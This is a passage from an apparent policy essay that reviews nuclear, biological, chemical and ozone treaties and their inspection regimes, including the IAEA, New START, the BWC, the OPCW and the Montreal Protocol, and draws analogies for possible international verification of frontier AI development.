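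The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of 8. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. With the 4 kg threshold, a cheat would need only two cans from the store above, so inspectors would have to measure 69 cans to keep a 90 per cent chance of detection.

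Material in cans is easier to account for than material at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. There the material moves through tanks and pipes, and nobody can measure it exactly. A plant that extracts 8 tonnes a year might have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, in its annual balance. The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. At that limit, the annual accounts alone would give it a 90 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if about 2.9 standard errors or more were missing, which is roughly 235 kg, or 29 significant quantities. Accounting alone would therefore miss a theft carried out slowly in small amounts, though inspectors can reduce the amount that could go unnoticed by taking stock more often and watching the plant closely.

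### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These safeguards apply to material that a state has declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and passed its inspections through the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it on a site they had been visiting regularly. One of Iraq's methods used huge magnets, a Manhattan Project technique that the Americans had long since abandoned as inefficient. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel, but the war stopped it.

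The agency's agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice its inspectors checked only what the state had declared. In 1993 the agency began work on ways to check for secret activities too. It could adopt some of these under its existing powers, but the rest required states to agree to a new document, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report on more of their industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacture, and let inspectors into more places, often at a day's notice or less. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards.

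However, the protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 27 years after the agency adopted it, 137 of the 182 states with full agreements had it in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even after a scandal as large as Iraq's, the reform took six years to write, and many states still have not accepted it.

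Inspection also succeeded in Iraq. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway and found no such programme. States considering inspection have reason to remember that Iraq was invaded even though it had let inspectors in and they had reported honestly.

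### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors detecting a violation that no one then stopped. Soon after its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, laboratory analysis showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

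A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty again the following month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors later returned for a time, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, according to Georgia Tech, and outsiders now rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions after the tests, when it was too late to do more than punish North Korea. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

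The 1994 deal deserves some credit for eight years without new plutonium. But the treaty's exit clause allowed a state to gain nuclear knowledge and build facilities under cover of membership and then leave, and the Council had no agreed response when one did.

### Iran

Iran has stayed in the treaty so far. It secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the permanent members agreed on sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and unusually close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching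 uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors had planned to see it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel started bombing that day, and the United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

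The IAEA also lost track of Iran's existing stock. Its last estimate before the strikes was about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that this material was still unaccounted for after nearly a year and a half. Iran had given the agency no access to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also brought attacks on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

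Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador to the agency as saying that blaming Iran for the interruption confuses the victim with the aggressor. Iran's argument is self-serving, given how much it had hidden before it was bombed. But this is also a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off, because an inspector who confirmed where the uranium is would reveal a target to Iran's enemies.

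The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so they probably set back production. They also ended the monitoring that showed how much uranium Iran had and where. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends on what Iran does with its uranium stock, which nobody outside the country can now see. In November, the Russian agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that several bills to take Iran out of the NPT were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities.

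### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke. Nine have them now: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Kennedy was warning of a danger while arguing for a test ban, so the lower total is weaker evidence of success than it looks. Still, hardly anybody in 1963 would have expected the number to be as low as nine today.

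No country has tested a nuclear weapon while a member of the NPT, apart from the five that the treaty allows to have them. But the treaty may not be the reason, because states that don't want a bomb are the most willing to renounce it. Sweden had a serious weapons programme but was already winding it down before the treaty was ready to sign. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry by inspecting each other, and joined the NPT only afterwards.

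American pressure seems to explain the hardest cases better than the treaty does. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States threatened its loans and military support. Taiwan shut down a weapons effort in 1988 after the United States learned of it from a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA. Both had already ratified the NPT, but they stopped because their protector made them. American protection is also part of the reason West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb. Pressure works less well on states that do not depend on the United States, and the United States does not always apply it. In the 1980s it did little about Pakistan's bomb because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

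Cost explains less about why most countries lack nuclear weapons than people once expected. Pakistan and North Korea were both poor when they built theirs, though Libya tried for decades and spent a lot of money without getting close. Lack of interest explains the most cases, because most countries have never had a weapons programme. But it depends partly on the other causes, since a government is less interested in the bomb if it has a powerful ally, or if inspectors can assure it that its neighbours aren't building one.

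It is hard to determine how much each cause contributed. Most plausibly, alliances and pressure stopped several of the states that really wanted a bomb, while the treaty gave everyone else an easy way to reassure one another. The treaty also gave the United States a rule to cite and inspectors who supplied some of the evidence. If so, the NPT would have achieved much less without American backing, but it also spared the United States from having to threaten many more countries.

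The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for AI. It required most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons, which they did not much want, and gave them civilian nuclear technology in return. Nearly every government wants more capable AI, and a strict agreement would have to restrict the civilian technology itself. The treaty also relied on the nuclear powers' promise about their own arsenals, whereas a halt to frontier AI would have to bind the leaders in AI first.

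### Limits between the United States and Russia

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals separately, through bilateral agreements that began with SALT I in 1972. No international authority enforced these agreements. Each side relied on its own intelligence, later some mutual inspection, and the fear of retaliation. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. The treaties contributed to this decline, but so did the end of the Cold War, which made large cuts attractive to both sides regardless of the treaties.

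New START, signed in 2010, was the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never restarted. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for returning were an end to American support for Ukraine and talks that included Britain and France. He said Russia would keep to the central limits in the meantime.

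The period that followed was an unplanned test of how much a country can verify without inspectors. American officials were highly confident that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but they thought it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. A small excess hardly matters when a state has well over a thousand warheads, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement where one hidden violation was enough to cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

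In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but the United States gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A day later an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. Washington wants China included, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. From its point of view, equal limits would be pointless and unequal ones would lock in its inferiority.

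Little has happened since. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time once they began. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control negotiations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration.

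The lapse also weakens the NPT, because the other members gave up the bomb partly in return for the nuclear-armed states' promise to negotiate disarmament. Members review the treaty roughly every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* lists the Middle East conflict and Iran's nuclear programme among the points of dispute. The conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime". *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the draft they rejected was very modest and would largely have reaffirmed what members had already agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and North Korea is the only member that has ever announced its withdrawal.

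## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Making biological or chemical weapons is harder to tell apart from ordinary industry than making nuclear weapons. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to produce and have few ordinary uses, so nuclear inspectors have something distinctive to look for. But a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and nerve agents are chemically close to some pesticides. Governments have banned both biological and chemical weapons completely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and relies on its members to comply, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

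### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may not have weapons designed to deliver them either. The treaty entered into force in 1975, and almost every country has joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose rather than by a list of organisms, because a laboratory may need anthrax to test a vaccine. The ban therefore also applies to organisms discovered or designed later. But an inspector who found a flask of anthrax would have to establish why it was there. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants had rejected inspection of national atomic plants for much the same reason.

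The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had opposed inspections on its soil for decades. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons were unreliable and nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. Because the United States was disarming anyway, an unverified Soviet promise to do the same was better than none.

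American and British officials also doubted that inspection could work, and their doubts were reasonable. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing plutonium by subtracting the amount they find from the amount on record, but this method doesn't work for bacteria, because they multiply. A culture that doubles every 30 minutes grows about a millionfold in ten hours (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000), as long as it has food and room. A state could destroy all but one frozen vial of its stock before an inspection and regrow the rest afterwards, provided it still had the fermenters and the trained staff.

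### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after it signed the treaty. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. The civilian work helped it recruit scientists and gave it an innocent explanation for its fermenters. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people. Engineers designed its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year if war came.

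Western governments knew little about this. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The first detailed account of Biopreparat came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989.

Even visiting the sites did little to settle whether the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites and saw production capacity far beyond any obvious civilian need, as well as chambers for testing explosives. Their hosts offered explanations for all of it and kept them out of some rooms. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The United States has continued to accuse Russia of running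 an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Alibek wrote that he believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. The lack of inspectors helped to hide the Soviet programme. It also left the United States with no good way to show that it didn't have one, which did further harm if many of Alibek's colleagues shared his belief.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

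In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspectors. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

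The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The group worked by consensus, so the other members could not continue without the United States.

Mahley's objection about catching cheats was partly right. Short visits to declared sites would not have found an undeclared one, and Biopreparat had shown how much evidence a host could explain away. But most supporters wanted to make cheating harder and to give states a routine way to ask questions, and did not expect proof of compliance.

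That September, the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, which helped explain some of the worry about secrecy. In one, Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment for about $1.6 million. The team grew only harmless bacteria. It wanted to know whether somebody could build such a plant unnoticed, and the project suggested that they could.

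American opposition was decisive, but it may not have been the only obstacle, since China, Iran and several other countries also disliked parts of the text.

### Four staff and a draft report

The biological treaty now has an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects members' annual reports on their laboratories. The unit has four staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

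In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the August session in Geneva, records that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally. Every paragraph remains provisional until the group adopts the whole report by consensus, so the group is further from success than that figure suggests. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding.

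Even full agreement on the draft would not create inspectors, because the delegates' negotiations on verification were mainly about what a further working group would discuss. The draft would also enlarge the support unit, but CBW Events (2026) reported in February that the new staff numbers were blank.

The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group reports to a review conference in 2027, and the following one is due in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events.

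### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they had to declare and destroy any they owned. Here too the ban depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. But the drafters added three lists, called schedules, so that companies would know what to report:

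| Group | Examples | Peaceful uses | When a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | At very small quantities; a state may hold 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (inks, mustard gas) | Some | Above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Above 30 tonnes a year |
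| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Ordinary industry | Usually above 200 tonnes a year |

Members update their declarations every year. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the timetable. A state reports past activity within 90 days of the end of the year. It declares planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned work with chemicals on the other two schedules at least 60 days before.

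In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site to check that the declaration is correct. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. The OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, including visits to over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared, which left about three in five unvisited. Inspectors watched the destruction of weapons much more closely.

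Challenge inspections are for suspected cheating, and they can take place anywhere on a member's territory. Two pages of the treaty text, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set out the procedure:

1. A member sends the OPCW a request with its reasons for suspicion and, in due course, the location of the site.
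2. The 41 states on the Executive Council have 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of their arrival, and bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36.
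5. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival.

With the minimum notice, a state could therefore have up to five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. That is enough time to clear out a small laboratory, but not to empty a large weapons depot unnoticed. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or private cars, so somebody could carry out a few grams of nerve agent in a pocket.

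The host also has a right to "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, log off computers and limit the testing of samples to chemicals on the treaty's schedules and their breakdown products. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is innocent. These rules are a detailed attempt to solve the transparency-security trade-off. No state, including the United States and Russia, can veto the inspection.

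But no member has ever requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. States have reasons to hesitate. A request might expose their intelligence sources or provoke a hostile request in return, and if the inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could claim to have been cleared. After almost thirty years without a request, the first one would also look like a serious escalation.

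### Destroyed stockpiles and continued attacks

On 7 July 2023 the last declared chemical weapon was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Most of it had belonged to Russia, which finished in 2017, and to the United States, which finished eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the only countries still outside the treaty. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon that armies already owned. However, inspectors could confirm the destruction only of weapons that states had declared.

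Syria showed how much that qualification matters. It joined the convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure and the threat of air strikes, after a chemical attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed more than 1,000 people according to US intelligence. Associated Press (2026) reports that President Assad's government declared weapons at 26 locations. The government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some of its weapons and went on using them. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had attacked people with sarin and chlorine. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it is not on any of the schedules because water companies and many factories need it.

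The inspectors suspected the fraud early. From 2014 onwards they could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, but they could not prove what was missing. The proof came after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and archives. In May 2026 inspectors found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin (Abdulghany, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, 2026). By then, according to Syria's UN envoy, the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (UN Geneva, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen Syria destroy since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026).

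Syria's punishment was slow and mild. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and in November 2017 vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that identified who was responsible for attacks. No OPCW member has a veto, so the members were able to vote the following year to let the organisation name the attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, an unprecedented step. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026. Majority voting therefore allowed the OPCW to identify attackers despite Russia's veto, but it produced no penalty stronger than the suspension of voting rights.

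The treaty probably still saved lives in Syria, because Assad's forces would have been more dangerous with another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Western governments also accuse Russia itself of using chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the bottle that held it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the same family, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations.

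OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison in the Skripal and Navalny cases. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and in 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time, but these are minor consequences for a great power.

### Why one ban has inspectors

Chemical inspection has succeeded mainly at supervising the destruction of large stockpiles whose owners had agreed to give them up, and few states had a biological equivalent to destroy. Germs are also easier to hide, but this explains less of the difference between the two bans than it seems to. Chemical arsenals weighed thousands of tonnes and needed depots, special factories and large amounts of precursor chemicals, so it made sense to count them. Yet Syria hid dozens of chemical bombs from a working inspectorate for more than a decade, and outsiders could not prove what Biopreparat was doing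 even though it was enormous.

Industry also responded differently to the two treaties. American chemical companies helped negotiators design the chemical treaty's inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve it in 1997. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and avoid the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants, where a sample of a production strain might give away years of work. Pfizer had a bad experience hosting Russian inspectors in 1994 under a separate agreement. However, good treaty design may partly explain the chemical industry's support, since the chemical treaty's thresholds and managed access protected companies from the inspections they feared most.

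Military usefulness, which Lamberth and Scharre treat as a main obstacle to arms control, gives a less direct explanation. Low military value more plausibly made governments careless than made verification easier. Gas is much less effective against troops with masks and suits, but American planners thought even less of germs, so if low value helped verification, the biological treaty should have been the easier one to verify. Armies had fought with gas and wanted proof that their enemies had given it up, while the American government thought so little of germs that it accepted a promise, though the Soviet government evidently valued them more highly.

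Timing also mattered. The biological treaty dates from a period when the Soviet Union refused inspections at home. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in 1987, Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds had shown how dangerous chemical weapons were, and the chemical negotiators finished in 1992, when relations between the great powers were unusually good. Negotiators on the biological protocol started in earnest only in 1995. By the time they had a text, the United States had a new administration that distrusted multilateral arms control. They might have succeeded if they had started earlier, although they would still have had to deal with the drug companies and the difficulty of detection.

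Two cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. Chemical weapons were harder to hide, and their ban had more industry support and better timing, so any one of these factors or a combination could explain the difference. A useful comparison would need a weapon that was easy to hide but whose ban had industry support, or one whose ban was well timed but opposed by industry. The two treaties also influenced each other. The biological treaty committed its members to keep negotiating a chemical ban, and the chemical inspectorate later served as a model for the biological protocol.

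It is unclear which ban has worked better. States have used chemical weapons repeatedly since 1997, while nobody has confirmed a biological attack by a state since 1975. CBW Events credits the biological treaty with a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading widely. That may be right, but biological weapons are also harder to aim than chemical ones, attacks with them are harder to recognise, and inspectors tend to uncover violations that would otherwise remain unknown.

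### Small, ordinary-looking facilities

Inspection depends more on the size of what inspectors must find than on whether the technology has civilian uses. The chemical treaty can exempt small plants from inspection because a militarily useful arsenal requires tonnes of agent. That approach fails when a few grams are enough, as in the Salisbury poisoning. Training a frontier AI model is like building a chemical arsenal because the data centres are hard to hide. A finished model is more like a vial of pathogen in a freezer. It fits on a few storage drives, anyone who has it can copy it, and an inventory would not reveal the copies. Inspectors who could verify a limit on large training runs might therefore have no way to find a stolen or secretly retained model.

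Lists and thresholds also need constant revision. Novichok agents were illegal as weapons from the start, but members did not add them to a schedule until more than a year and a half after the Salisbury attack. Better algorithms could make a compute threshold for AI obsolete much faster. A ban based on purpose would not go out of date, but inspectors would have to work out what a data centre was training and why, and much of the evidence would be commercially secret.

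Making a weapon takes skill as well as equipment, and the need for skill has offered some protection so far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and its own chemical plant. It killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. According to The Brussels Times, Guterres warned the Geneva meeting that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. If so, the need for skill will offer less protection, and governments will have more small sites to worry about.

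In both the Soviet Union and Syria, insiders revealed violations that visitors had been unable to expose. Pasechnik disclosed Biopreparat's work after defecting during a business trip to Paris, the chance he had been waiting for, and Syria's new government opened files that Assad's government had hidden. An agreement on AI could try to encourage such disclosures by protecting employees who report violations and giving inspectors the right to interview staff in private. These measures would work best in countries where staff can speak or leave safely.

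## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the industrial chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People who favour international control of AI often cite it because it worked. In one respect, it is also closer to what they want than the weapons treaties are, because it made companies all over the world stop selling a profitable civilian product, whereas the NPT lets its members keep their civilian nuclear industries.

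### From a prediction to a phase-out

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere because they react with almost nothing near the ground. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

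The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, but other governments wanted more evidence. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when governments met in Montreal and agreed to halve the production and consumption of CFCs by about the end of the century.

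In 1990 the parties went further and agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, 36 years after Molina and Rowland's prediction.

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The atmosphere is recovering more slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end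 of the year.

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusual winds around Antarctica and says recovery is still on track. One of its scientific partners estimates that the 2026 hole would have been roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

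The treaty also exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

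### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 therefore consumes 90. If the treaty had limited production alone, a member could have closed its factories and imported the same chemicals from a non-member.

Members can tighten the limits without writing a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the richer members and a majority of the poorer ones. The new limit binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it. The Protocol is therefore formally supranational, although in practice members have decided by consensus. This procedure covers only substances already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that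 ratify it. Members adopted such an amendment in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The protocol deals with countries that stay out by restricting trade with them. Members may not trade ozone-depleting substances, or products that contain them, such as refrigerators, with these countries. The drafters also planned to ban trade in products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but experts decided that customs officers could not enforce this.

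Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund that covers their costs of doing so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had promised the money. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

The procedure for members that break the rules is lenient. A committee of ten members reviews the case and usually recommends a timetable and some help. Harsher measures, such as suspending a member's trading rights under the treaty, are available but rarely used. In 1995 Russia warned the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They arranged aid and restricted its exports in the meantime, and Russia closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000. Governments that expect help have a reason to admit problems early, which the governments that cheated on the weapons treaties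 did not have.

### Why staying out stopped paying

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. An example with invented numbers shows how they could have worked.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and benefits every country, itself included, by 1. If all ten join a treaty to give up CFCs, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. But joining costs a country 5 and adds only 1 to its own benefit, so it is always better off by 4 if it stays out and lets the others protect the ozone layer.

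Now suppose that members ban trade with non-members, and that each country loses 1 for every country it can no longer trade with. If k of the other nine have joined, a country gets (k + 1) − 5 − (9 − k), or 2k − 13, by joining. By staying out it gets k − k, which is always 0, because the lost trade cancels the benefit it gets from the members.

| Others already in | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
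|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

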